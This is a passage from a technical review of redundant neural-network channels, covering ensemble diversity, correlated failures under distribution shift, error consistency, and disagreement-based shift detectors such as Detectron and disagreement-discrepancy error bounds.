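Both 2022 studies used convolutional networks trained from scratch, and later results are more favourable to diversity. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty on CIFAR-10. Mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs most reliably, though according to the paper this can depend on the shift. The measure closest to what a comparator detects, which is zero whenever the networks' top answers agree, gave a weaker signal. Comparing whole sets of probabilities should therefore reveal more than comparing only top answers.

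Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, tested many uncertainty methods with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A single network was highly competitive at abstaining on familiar images that it was likely to get wrong, but the epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble was clearly better at detecting textures and iNaturalist images from unseen classes. Xia and Bouganis had found the opposite on iNaturalist with the same architecture but only 200 familiar classes. The advantage of an ensemble thus varies with the set-up, and neither study explains the difference.

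Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) tested this on pretrained vision transformers in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*. They fine-tuned four copies on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10, which has different classes, as the unfamiliar data. The AUC measures how reliably a score ranks unfamiliar images above familiar ones. The middle row follows from the other two by subtraction.

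| | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Increase | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 0.451 | 1.247 | 2.8 times | 0.819 |
| Average entropy of the networks | 0.341 | 0.893 | 2.6 times | – |
| Diversity (mutual information) | 0.110 | 0.354 | 3.2 times | 0.825 |

Diversity increased slightly more than single-network uncertainty and was a slightly better detector than total entropy. These figures come from a single run, so the small difference in AUC may be due to chance. On familiar images, diversity was worse at finding errors. Accuracy on the remaining images was 94.2% when Turkoglu and colleagues discarded the 20% with the least confident averaged predictions, but 92.4% when they discarded the 20% with the most diversity.

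They also tested an ensemble that needs far fewer resources because its members share most of their weights and only rescale parts of the pretrained network. Its diversity on unfamiliar images was 0.026, less than a tenth of the ordinary ensemble's, but its AUC was 0.827. A detector that ranks images can use tiny differences between members as long as those differences are larger on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. A comparator needs the channels to choose different classes, and such similar members would presumably do so only when two classes are almost tied.

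### When ensembles stop disagreeing

Diversity can also shrink as models become larger. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this "epistemic uncertainty collapse" and first demonstrates it where the cause is clear. He trained 24 small residual networks on CIFAR-10, divided them into groups ranging from 24 single networks to two groups of 12, and averaged the predictions within each group. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them fell steadily on photographs of street numbers, which are unfamiliar to these networks, and it slowly became less effective at detecting those photographs.

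Averaging reduces the random differences between independently trained networks. If each channel averages $n$ networks, the variance between channels is $1/n$ of the variance between single networks. A developer who turns each channel into an ensemble to make it more accurate therefore leaves less disagreement for the comparator to detect. The differences still exist within each channel, because total diversity is the sum of diversity between channels and diversity within them. A monitor could recover these differences by comparing the individual networks as well as the channels.

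Kirsch found a similar decline without any grouping. He trained ensembles of ten simple networks on handwritten digits and increased the width of their layers up to 64-fold. Accuracy stayed about the same, but mutual information fell on digits, clothing pictures and street numbers. Mutual information still became slightly better at telling clothing from digits, so disagreement can fall sharply without making a detector that ranks inputs much worse. Kirsch reports that Fellaji and Pennerath, who had described the decline shortly before, found that detection became markedly worse for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

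Kirsch proposes that a wide network already works like an ensemble because its layers average over many internal parts. He extracted ten sub-networks from one wide network without retraining its weights, and together they recovered most of the mutual information of a separately trained ensemble. He notes that this result is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. Theory for infinitely wide networks also predicts the decline, since under suitable conditions such networks learn the same function from any random start. Lee and colleagues' random features models showed the same decline but kept the disagreement that came from different training data. Developers of large channels therefore have a reason to vary the training data as well as the random seeds.

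#### Shared layers and smoothing

Size is one cause of collapse, and sharing a frozen network is another. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis et al., 2026) studied ensembles of heads on one frozen network, which tend to converge on the same function. A penalty that pushed the heads' weights towards right angles made the weights different, but the heads still made nearly identical predictions. The variance between them on familiar images was 0.00005, compared with 0.0221 for separately trained networks. Penalising correlated activations instead of similar weights, a method related to the diversity losses above, raised the variance to 0.0093. On two stronger frozen networks, the AUC for detecting street numbers was higher with the activation penalty than with the weight penalty, at 0.912 compared with 0.892 on one and 0.946 compared with 0.922 on the other.

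In other networks, the architecture itself limits disagreement. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, trained ensembles of five models on eight datasets of graphs, such as road networks and molecules. Each model repeatedly combines information from neighbouring points in a graph. Independently trained models ended up with different weights but nearly the same predictions, even in ensembles of ten. They made more errors on shifted versions of two datasets, but ensembling still raised the probability given to the correct answers by less than 3%.

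Vieira and colleagues explain this with a bound on the variance between networks, summed over all nodes. If every network fits the labelled nodes exactly, then

$$\text{total variance} \le \frac{\rho - E_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

Here $\rho$ is an upper limit on how much predictions change between neighbouring nodes, measured as an expected sum of squared differences. $E_{\min}$ is the smallest such sum that any prediction fitting the labels can have, and $\lambda$ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to labelled ones. The networks all agree at the labelled nodes, so if their predictions can change only slightly from one node to the next, they cannot differ much at the unlabelled nodes in between.

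Networks do not always disagree where the data leave them unconstrained, because the architecture can constrain them there too. On a map of traffic speeds, the ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere, while that of a Gaussian process rose away from the measured locations. The ensemble's probabilities fitted the true speeds worse than the same guess at every location. Vieira and colleagues suggest that diversity techniques designed for graphs, or architectures that do not combine neighbouring information in this way, may do better.

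## Can channels that fail separately in testing fail together after a shift?

Two channels that almost never fail on the same test input can still often fail together in use, even if neither channel changes. In the 1980s, software engineers explained how this happens in redundant systems made of separately written programs. Their explanation depends only on which inputs each channel gets wrong and how often those inputs occur, so it applies to neural networks too.

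### Inputs that are hard for everyone

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) imagined a large population of programmers who each write a program to the same specification. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of these programs that fail on input $x$, and let the usage distribution $Q$ give the probability of each input. A program picked at random fails on an input drawn from $Q$ with probability $\mathbb{E}[\theta]$, the average of $\theta(x)$ over $Q$.

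Two programs picked independently both fail on input $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the joint failure rate expected if the programs failed independently. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is never negative. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the programs fail independently only if practically every input is equally hard. Even teams that never communicate will therefore write programs that tend to fail together, because one program's failure suggests that the input is hard.

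*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) illustrates this with a toy system in which every program handles 99% of inputs correctly and the remaining 1% are hard to varying degrees. The average program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If programs failed independently, two of them would both fail on 0.0034% of inputs, but in this system they both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as often. When one program fails, the other also fails 64% of the time.

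Eckhardt and Lee's model also covers majority voting. If a fraction $\theta$ of all programs fail on an input $x$, a vote among three programs fails on it with probability $3\theta^2(1-\theta) + \theta^3$. The vote is less likely to fail than a single program when $\theta$ is below one half, and more likely to fail when $\theta$ is above one half. For example, if 80% of programs fail on an input, the vote fails 89.6% of the time. A shift that brings in many such inputs can therefore make a voting system less reliable than a single channel.

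The best-known experiment on this question is Knight and Leveson's from 1986. As Littlewood and colleagues recount, the experimenters ran 27 separately written programs on a million test cases and found far more simultaneous failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently. Systems that took the majority answer of three programs were still ten times as reliable on average as single programs, although some of them were worse than some single programs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar excess for programs written by AI agents, with 429 simultaneous failures in a million tests, compared with about 115 expected under independence.

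### Forcing the channels to differ

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function. For neural networks, a method would be a training recipe, and $\theta_A(x)$ would be the share of networks trained with recipe $A$ that fail on $x$. The joint failure rate becomes

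$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the channels fail together less often than independent channels would. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from the Knight and Leveson experiment and a negative one in data from an experiment with planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived, and see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system.

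If two methods are equally reliable but have different difficulty functions, a pair with one channel from each should still have fewer joint failures on average than a pair built by one method. But if the second method is much less reliable, it can add more joint failures than its diversity prevents. Littlewood and colleagues note that one can construct cases in which mixing methods makes a system that takes the majority of three channels worse.

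A deployed system contains two particular networks rather than random draws from a population. The formula still holds if each network's difficulty function is 1 on inputs where that network fails and 0 elsewhere. Only the choice of input is then random. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs always come from the same distribution, and a distribution shift breaks this assumption. The shift changes the weights of the inputs in the averages and the covariance, so the covariance can change size or sign even though the networks stay the same.

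### The same pair in clear weather and in snow

Suppose two channels label each input "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". In testing, 10% of inputs come from night driving, 10% contain glare and 80% are clear. Channel A fails on 20% of night inputs and channel B on 20% of glare inputs, and each fails on 1% of all others. Within each condition, they fail independently. The joint failure rate in testing is therefore

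$$0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.00048$$

In use, snow replaces 20 of the 80 points of clear weather, and each channel fails on half of the snow inputs. The middle column of the table shows the results if the channels fail independently on those inputs, and the last column shows the results if both fail on the same half.

| | Testing | In use, independent failures in snow | In use, same failures in snow |
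|---|---|---|---|
| Each channel fails | 2.9% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Joint failures expected if independent | 0.084% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Covariance, in percentage points | −0.036 | +3.4 | +8.4 |
| Actual joint failures | 0.048% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Disagreement | 5.7% | 15.3% | 5.3% |
| Share of each channel's errors exposed | 98% | 60% | 21% |

In testing, the pair does better than independent channels would, because inputs that are hard for A are easy for B, and vice versa. Snow is hard for both. If the channels fail independently of each other in snow, joint failures go from about half as frequent as independence would predict in testing to about three times as frequent as it would predict after the shift. Each channel fails about four times as often as in testing, but the two fail together about a hundred times as often. The test results could not have shown this, because the test data contained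 no snow, so snow had no weight in the covariance.

Disagreement nearly triples in the middle column, so an engineer would at least notice that something had changed. In the last column it is slightly lower than in testing, so an engineer who watched only the disagreement rate would see no problem, even though both channels fail on one input in ten.

The joint failure rate can also rise without any new condition. If the system operates only at night, A fails on 20% of inputs, B on 1%, and both on 0.2%, which is four times the joint rate in testing. The negative covariance came from the mixture of night and glare, so it disappears when only one of them occurs.

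Littlewood and colleagues divide the covariance into two parts. The first measures whether the channels' failure rates are high in the same conditions. The second measures whether the channels fail on the same inputs within a condition, averaged over the conditions. In the middle column, all 3.4 points come from the first part, because snow is hard for both channels. In the last column, the second part adds another 5 points.

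### How networks come to share hard inputs

The middle column requires only that both channels learned from data without snow. Neither network has learned what a pedestrian looks like in snow, so both may fail often, though for different reasons.

Even then, failures within snow are unlikely to be fully independent, because some snow is heavier. Suppose half of the snow inputs show light snow, where each channel independently fails 20% of the time, and half show heavy snow, where each independently fails 80% of the time. Each channel still fails on half of all snow inputs, but both fail on 34%, instead of the 25% expected if their failures were independent across all snow. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models that write and check software, gives the general rule that if two failure rates both rise with a shared difficulty, their covariance cannot be negative.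 The paper adds that such models may share the prior that determines what is hard for them, as well as the hard problem itself.

The last column describes channels that rely on the same misleading cue, or shortcut. If both networks have learned to recognise pedestrians partly by the pavement under their feet, snow that covers the pavement makes both miss the same people. The shortcut gives correct answers on test data, so it doesn't show up in either network's test errors. The networks in ODP-Bench that misclassified blond men had learned such a shortcut. Channels built on the same backbone are especially vulnerable to this because they also share its features.

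#### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured how much the errors of image classifiers overlap on unusual images. Their measure, error consistency, starts from the share of images $c_{\text{obs}}$ that two classifiers either both get right or both get wrong. Independent classifiers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would be expected to have a share of

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

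Error consistency is the excess over this value, as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

$\kappa$ is 0 for independent errors and 1 when both classifiers fail on exactly the same images. In the weather example, $\kappa$ is about −0.01 in testing. In use, it is 0.31 if the channels fail independently in snow and 0.76 if they fail on the same snow inputs.

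Geirhos and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet-trained convolutional networks on line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. On all three kinds of image, the networks' errors were more consistent with each other than people's were. The highest consistency, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in both depth and connections. If two networks with that consistency each failed on 40% of images, they would both fail on 35%, compared with 16% if their errors were independent.

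On the line drawings and the mixed pictures, the consistency between networks and people was close to zero, so the networks largely failed on images that people did not find especially hard. This suggests that the overlap comes from what the networks learned rather than from some images being unrecognisable. It does not prove that the networks share a particular shortcut, because different strategies can produce the same errors. The comparison among networks covers only the altered images, so it shows a high overlap after a shift but not how much the shift added. Geirhos and colleagues warn that ensembles of such networks may be less effective than one would like.

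#### Architecture changes the difficulty, but only partly

Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, applied Littlewood and Miller's model to image classifiers. They tested twelve networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on photographs corrupted with lines. These four illustrate the range:

| Network | Type | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with lines |
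|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 75.9% | 35.0% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | Convolutional, found by automated search | 74.8% | 51.1% |
| Swin tiny | Transformer | 81.3% | 55.3% |
| DeiT-base | Transformer | 83.3% | 64.1% |

The first two networks are about equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but the lines are much harder for ResNet50, so different architectures have different difficulty functions. All twelve networks got worse on the corrupted photographs, and even the best network's error rate more than doubled. The covariance between conditions is therefore positive for every pair of networks in any mixture of ordinary and corrupted photographs. Choosing a different architecture reduces joint failures here, mainly by making one channel more accurate on the corrupted photographs, but it cannot make this part of the covariance negative.

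Rosales and colleagues also tried to measure diversity in a way closer to the reasons for a network's answer, by comparing which pixels most influenced each network. They tested 364 groups of three networks on ordinary photographs. Groups whose networks relied on more varied pixels tended to gain more accuracy over their best member, whereas groups that disagreed more tended to gain less. Networks that rely on different parts of an image seem less likely to share a shortcut, but this result does not test that idea because it concerns accuracy on ordinary images.

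### Shared errors in language models

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found the structure of Eckhardt and Lee's model in numerical estimates. They gave 15 open-weight language models 529 questions that require rough estimation and collected about 350 answers from each model to each question. They measured each error in powers of ten.

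For a given question, the errors of separate answers from the same model were practically independent. But a median of 91% of the variation in error came from the model's average error on each question, which all its answers to that question share. Averaging 30 answers from one model therefore reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%.

Different models also erred on the same questions. Their average errors per question correlated at 0.60 to 0.69, even after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed a common tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Errors were not noticeably more alike among models from the same family. Groups of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than groups made from just one of those models, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. The cause of the shared errors is still unclear. Similar training text, features of the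 questions and mistakes in the answer key could all contribute, though an audit suggested that the answer key was not the main source.

The overlap also depended on the questions, with a correlation of 0.69 on the main set, 0.58 on questions from the Science Olympiad and 0.40 on questions about the number of objects in a container. This fits the covariance formula, in which the overlap depends on both the pair of models and the set of inputs. It is only weak evidence about distribution shift, because the sets differ in many ways and the last contains 15 questions.

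Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the models see each other's answers and revise their own. This reduced the spread of answers within a group by 93% but left the shared error on each question unchanged. If redundant channels behave the same way, letting them confer before comparing their answers would remove most of the warning signal without making the answers more accurate.

Most other measurements of shared errors among language models, including those described earlier, do not compare the same models before and after a shift. They also rarely identify why the errors are shared. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that three leading models make correlated forecasts because they have overlapping training text, similar training from human feedback and a common architecture, but it does not test these explanations.

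#### Hard tasks and blind spots

*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) presents a way to distinguish hard tasks from blind spots that two models share. It estimates a task's difficulty from how often the other models fail on it, then compares the pair's joint failures with those expected from independent models at that difficulty. A joint failure is stronger evidence of a shared blind spot when most other models solve the task. Replacing one of the pair with a model that solves the task may then help.

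This method can miss a blind spot that all the models share, because their shared failures make the task look hard. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) points out that agreement about which inputs are hard is a form of similarity between models, and may come from the data or from how developers built the models. Joint failures from either source do the same harm to a redundant system, but the source matters when choosing a remedy.

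### Coverage and certainty in each condition

Researchers who build redundant systems from neural networks often report coverage and certainty. Coverage is the share of inputs that at least one channel gets right, which is one minus the joint failure rate. Certainty is the share that all channels get right. With two channels and two classes, coverage minus certainty equals the disagreement rate.

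Counting whole images is too coarse for object detectors, because one image may contain many objects. Suppose an image contains a person whom both detectors find, a bicycle that only one finds and a dog that neither finds. Neither detector handles the whole image correctly, so counting by image gives zero for both coverage and certainty. Nagao and Machida count by object instead, which gives a coverage of two thirds and a certainty of one third.

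Nagao and Machida tested two ways to add channels to a single YOLOv8n detector in a simulated vehicle. The first adds cameras beside the original one and runs the same detector on their images. The second adds different detectors that run on the original camera's image.

| Channels | Cameras: coverage, certainty | Detectors: coverage, certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6%, 80.6% | 80.6%, 80.6% |
| 2 | 84.5%, 76.7% | 90.4%, 72.5% |
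| 3 | 86.7%, 73.9% | 93.2%, 70.0% |
| 5 | 90.3%, 68.7% | 95.6%, 62.8% |

A second detector raised coverage as much as four extra cameras did. Certainty fell in both cases because each added channel can also be wrong. Nagao and Machida show that the reliability of a system that combines the channels by voting lies between certainty and coverage, so a better voting rule can raise reliability only within that range.

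Coverage treats all joint failures alike, so developers of a pair that stops on disagreement should count silent failures separately.

These figures pool all the images from the drive, so they describe only that mixture of conditions. The weather example illustrates what pooling can hide:

| Condition | Coverage | Certainty | Share of inputs in testing | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99.99% | 98.0% | 80% | 60% |
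| Night | 99.8% | 79.2% | 10% | 10% |
| Glare | 99.8% | 79.2% | 10% | 10% |
| Snow, independent failures | 75% | 25% | 0% | 20% |
| All, in testing | 99.95% | 94.2% | | |
| All, in use | 95.0% | 79.6% | | |

To draw up such a table for a real system, developers would first sort labelled test data by operating condition, such as weather and time of day. The simulator that Nagao and Machida used can vary both. For each condition, the developers would then count the inputs on which any channel fails, all channels fail, and all channels give the same wrong answer. Dividing the joint failure rate by the product of the channels' own failure rates gives the ratio that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses. A ratio above 1 means that failures coincide more often than they would if they were independent. Finally, the developers would weight each condition by how often they expect it in use.

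Developers can use the separate rates to recalculate the total when the mixture changes, without testing the channels again. This works only if each condition is the same in use as in testing. A failure rate measured in light snow would be too low for a blizzard.

Measuring joint failures in each condition also takes a lot of data. By Littlewood and colleagues' figures, a system must handle about 4,600 inputs without a failure to show with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000. Developers who want that assurance about joint failures in each of ten conditions would need about 46,000 labelled inputs. If they know only each channel's failure rate in each condition, they can multiply the two channels' rates within each condition and average the products over the conditions. Littlewood and colleagues recommend that nobody claim a joint failure rate lower than this average, because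 channels usually fail together more often than independence predicts within a condition too. In the weather example the average is 5.0%, which is the true joint failure rate if the channels fail independently in snow, but half the true rate if they share a shortcut.

Measurements by group can also guide how a system combines its channels. In *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026) measure an ensemble's error separately for each class of input. They choose the networks' weights so that the total error grows slowly as the mix of classes moves away from that in the reference data. This worked better than the other methods they tested on several sets of shifted text. However, no choice of weights can correct an error that all the networks make.

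## Can disagreement between channels serve as an alarm for shift?

When two channels give different answers to the same input, at least one of them is wrong, and the system can stop or hand over control at once. But one disagreement is weak evidence that the data have shifted. If a pair disagrees on 5% of inputs in testing and on 8% after a shift, a single disagreement is only 1.6 times as likely on the shifted data. To detect the shift, an engineer has to measure the disagreement rate over a run of inputs, called a window, and compare it with the rate from testing.

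Schirmer and colleagues measured how well a score for a single image can reveal a shift. Using pairs drawn from 19 networks, they calculated how often each score ranks a corrupted CIFAR-10 photograph above a clean one, where 50% is chance. Disagreement between top answers scored 58.2% for the mildest corruption and 79.5% for the most severe. A network's confidence did slightly better, at 60.3% and 82.9%. The Hellinger distance, which compares all the class probabilities, was marginally better still, at 60.5% and 83.5%.

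### Counting disagreements over a window

Let $d_0$ be a pair's disagreement rate in testing and $d_1$ its rate after a shift. The number of independent inputs that a window needs is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{d_0(1-d_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{d_1(1-d_1)}}{d_1 - d_0}\right)^2$$

A false-alarm rate of 5% in ordinary windows gives $z_\alpha = 1.645$, and a 90% chance of detecting the shift gives $z_\beta = 1.282$. Detecting a rise in the disagreement rate from 5% to 8% then requires a window of about 550 inputs. The engineer expects about 28 disagreements per window in normal operation and 44 after the shift, and sets the alarm to go off at 37.

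The table applies the formula to pairs from earlier sections.

| Case | Disagreement before, after | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Small rise | 5%, 6% | 4,400 |
| Moderate rise | 5%, 8% | 550 |
| Pair A on CIFAR-10.1 | 5%, 11.4% | 140 |
| Pair B on CIFAR-10.1 | 8%, 15.9% | 130 |
| Snow, independent failures | 5.7%, 15.3% | 80 |
| Snow, same failures | 5.7%, 5.3% | No rise to detect |

These numbers apply only if the engineer knows the original rate precisely. If the engineer also has to estimate the 5% from a small sample, detecting a rise to 8% takes about 1,150 old inputs and as many new ones.

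#### Video frames and repeated tests

A camera that records 30 frames per second captures 550 frames in 18 seconds, but these frames are far from independent, because two channels that disagree about a cyclist in one frame will probably disagree in the next. Suppose a scene lasts ten seconds and the disagreements in any two of its 300 frames have a correlation of 0.5. The scene is then worth only 300/(1 + 299 × 0.5), or about two, independent frames. Collecting the equivalent of 550 independent frames therefore takes about 280 scenes, or 46 minutes of driving. An engineer who treated those 83,000 frames as independent would set the threshold far too low, and about 45% of ordinary windows would raise a false alarm.

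Repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. With a 5% false alarm rate per window, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 ordinary windows is 64%. To reduce the rate to one per 1,000 windows, the engineer needs about 1,160 independent inputs per window instead of 550. Each window then takes about 97 minutes, so a shift can go unnoticed for longer.

Sequential tests remove the need to fix a window in advance. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes tests whose evidence stays valid however often someone checks the results and whenever they stop. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a sequential test that controls false alarms and aims to keep the average detection delay short. It tests for a rise in a model's risk rather than in disagreement.

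### False alarms and missed shifts

A disagreement rate can rise without any harm to the system. In an earlier example, training made only the second channel worse, and disagreement rose from 5% to 8%. A shift can have the same effect. If the system uses the first channel's answers and keeps the second only as a check, it remains as accurate as before. Disagreement also rises from 5% to 8% if both error rates stay at 5% and joint failures fall from 2.5% to 1%, so the alarm goes off even though the pair has become safer.

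Monitors that use only inputs have the same difficulty separating harmless shifts from harmful ones. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which customers will leave. Recorded activity may fall because customers listen less or because a database error replaces some of their activity with zeros. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, but only the first makes customers more likely to leave. An estimator that assumed a real change in behaviour was off by 0.01 on the model's F1 score when the change was real and by 0.16 when it was a recording error. An estimator that assumed a recording error was off by 0.41 and 0.05 in the same two cases.

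The more dangerous error is a missed shift. In the snow example where both channels fail on the same inputs, each channel's error rate rises from 2.9% to 12.7% while disagreement falls slightly. A test for a rise in disagreement will almost never trigger an alarm. A test for changes in either direction would need about 34,000 independent inputs to detect the fall, and an engineer might well mistake the fall for an improvement.

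Comparing channels also cannot reveal a shift that changes the correct answers but not the inputs. Solozobov simulated such a shift on a dataset of about 590,000 card transactions, where fraud began to follow different rules while the transactions looked the same. A set of monitors that needed no labels missed it, although they detected changed inputs in every test.

### Training a critic to find disagreement

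An engineer can train a critic to disagree with one channel on the new inputs while still fitting the old data, instead of waiting for existing channels to disagree. If the old data firmly determine the answers to the new inputs, this training will be difficult. If it is easy, the old data are also consistent with other answers, so the channel's answers are less trustworthy.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, built a test called Detectron on this idea. It works as follows:

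1. Collect a small window of unlabelled new inputs, for example 20.
2. Train a critic to classify the old training data correctly and to contradict the deployed network on the new inputs. Stop early if its accuracy on held-out old data drops by more than 5%.
3. Remove the inputs on which the critic contradicts the network, and train another critic on the rest. Use up to five critics.
4. Record the share of new inputs on which at least one critic contradicted the network.
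5. Repeat the whole procedure 100 times with windows of old data that the network has not seen.
6. Raise the alarm if the share for the new inputs is above the 95th percentile of those 100 results.

The weight on disagreement has to be small, or the critic would misclassify old data in order to disagree on new inputs. For a window of $N$ inputs, Ginsberg and colleagues set it to $1/(N+1)$, so that contradicting the network on the whole window counts for less than classifying one more old example correctly. On a new input, the critic's loss is lowest when it spreads its probability evenly over all classes except the network's answer.

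Comparing the new window with old windows is essential because a critic trained for long enough can learn to contradict the network anywhere. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, the difference between old and new windows peaked after about 50 training batches, then shrank as the critics began to disagree with the network on everything. Ten batches were enough to distinguish new windows of 100 images from old ones almost perfectly.

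Ginsberg and colleagues also found that removing the images on which the critics disagreed with the deployed network raised that network's accuracy on the rest. The critics therefore tended to disagree with the network where it was wrong.

#### Compared with other alarms

Detectron's competitors included an ordinary ensemble, the closest of these methods to comparing fixed channels. Two others don't use disagreement. The confidence test checks whether the network's class probabilities are distributed differently on old and new inputs, and the input test trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Each cell in the table gives the share of shifted windows that a method detected at a 5% false alarm rate, first for windows of 10 inputs and then for windows of 50. The heart disease data come from different hospitals.

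| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, disagreement | 23%, 74% | 10%, 13% | 2%, 32% |
| Ensemble, entropy | 33%, 68% | 14%, 82% | 13%, 64% |
| Confidence test | 7%, 12% | 16%, 87% | 13%, 46% |
| Input test | 3%, 4% | 11%, 59% | 15%, 98% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37%, 83% | 97%, 96% | 24%, 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35%, 92% | 97%, 100% | 45%, 100% |

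Ordinary disagreement worked fairly well on CIFAR-10.1, where the confidence test was nearly useless. On Camelyon17, the confidence test did much better. With windows of 50 tissue images from a new hospital, it detected 87% of the shifted windows, while ensemble disagreement detected 13%. The same ensemble's entropy detected 82%, so the networks' probabilities had clearly changed, even though their top answers apparently differed little more often than before. A redundant system that compares only top answers would have missed most of these shifts.

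Detectron detected 97% of the Camelyon17 shifts from only ten images. It can detect a shift even when fixed channels fail together, because its critic can learn a different solution. For example, if both channels recognise pedestrians by the pavement and snow covers it, a critic may fit the old labels using body shape and then disagree with the channels in snow. The critic would not help if every solution that fits the old data gave the same wrong answer on the new data.

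Each test requires the old training data and the training of new models, so the method suits periodic checks better than an alarm that must respond within a second. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that it can miss harmful shifts when many different models of the chosen type fit the old data equally well. In that case, critics may also disagree often on old windows, so the new window no longer stands out.

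### From disagreement to a limit on the error rate

Detectron reports that something has changed but not how much accuracy the network has lost. The bound of Rosenfeld and Garg turns a critic's disagreement into an upper limit on the error rate. Write $\epsilon_S(h, h')$ for the disagreement between a network $h$ and a critic $h'$ on old data, and $\epsilon_T(h, h')$ for their disagreement on new data. The disagreement discrepancy is

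$$\Delta(h, h') = \epsilon_T(h, h') - \epsilon_S(h, h')$$

If the critic always gave the correct label $y^*$, its disagreement with the network would be the network's error rate. The error rate on new data therefore equals the old error rate plus $\Delta(h, y^*)$. The bound puts the critic's discrepancy in place of this unknown quantity, which is safe only under the assumption described earlier, $\Delta(h, h') \geq \Delta(h, y^*)$. With $n_S$ old and $n_T$ new examples, the error rate on new data is then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no higher than

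$$\hat\epsilon_S(h) + \hat\Delta(h, h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2 n_S n_T}}$$

where the hats mark values measured on the samples. With 5,000 old and 5,000 new examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term adds 4.8 points to the 23% limit in the earlier example. With only 550 new examples, it adds 7.8.

Apart from these sampling terms, the assumption is equivalent to the bound, as Rosenfeld and Garg point out, so the theorem is only as reliable as the assumption. They expect the assumption to be likely to fail under domain-adversarial training, which makes old and new inputs look alike in a network's internal features. A critic that uses those features has trouble agreeing with the network on the old inputs while disagreeing with it on the new ones, even if the network is often wrong on the new ones.

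The experiments compared the bound with confidence-based estimates on a wide range of image datasets. In the table, a bound is valid if the true error rate does not exceed it, and the distance is the average gap between the bound and the true error rate, in percentage points.

| Method | Ordinary features: valid, distance | Domain-adversarial features: valid, distance |
|---|---|---|
| Critic on internal features | 100%, 28.1 | 100%, 19.2 |
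| Critic on output scores | 98.9%, 15.0 | 75.0%, 9.4 |
| Critic on output scores, no sampling term | 75.6%, 8.3 | 41.7%, 6.4 |
| Thresholded confidence | 30.0%, 6.7 | 18.3%, 8.4 |

On ordinary features, the confidence method came closer to the true error rate but usually underestimated it. The critic on output scores almost never underestimated it, but its limit was about 15 percentage points too high on average. For instance, a network with a true error rate of 5% could easily get a limit of 20%. Used as an alarm, such a limit would rarely miss a serious loss of accuracy, but it would often go off when nothing was wrong.

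A redundant system can combine the bound with its own disagreement rate. Silent failures are a subset of joint failures, so the identity $d = e_1 + e_2 - b - s$ implies that the silent failure rate is at most $(e_1 + e_2 - d)/2$. If each channel's error rate is at most 23% and the channels disagree on 10% of inputs, at most 18% of inputs are silent failures. This limit is loose, but the disagreement rate alone gives no useful limit.

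### A flaw in how critics learn

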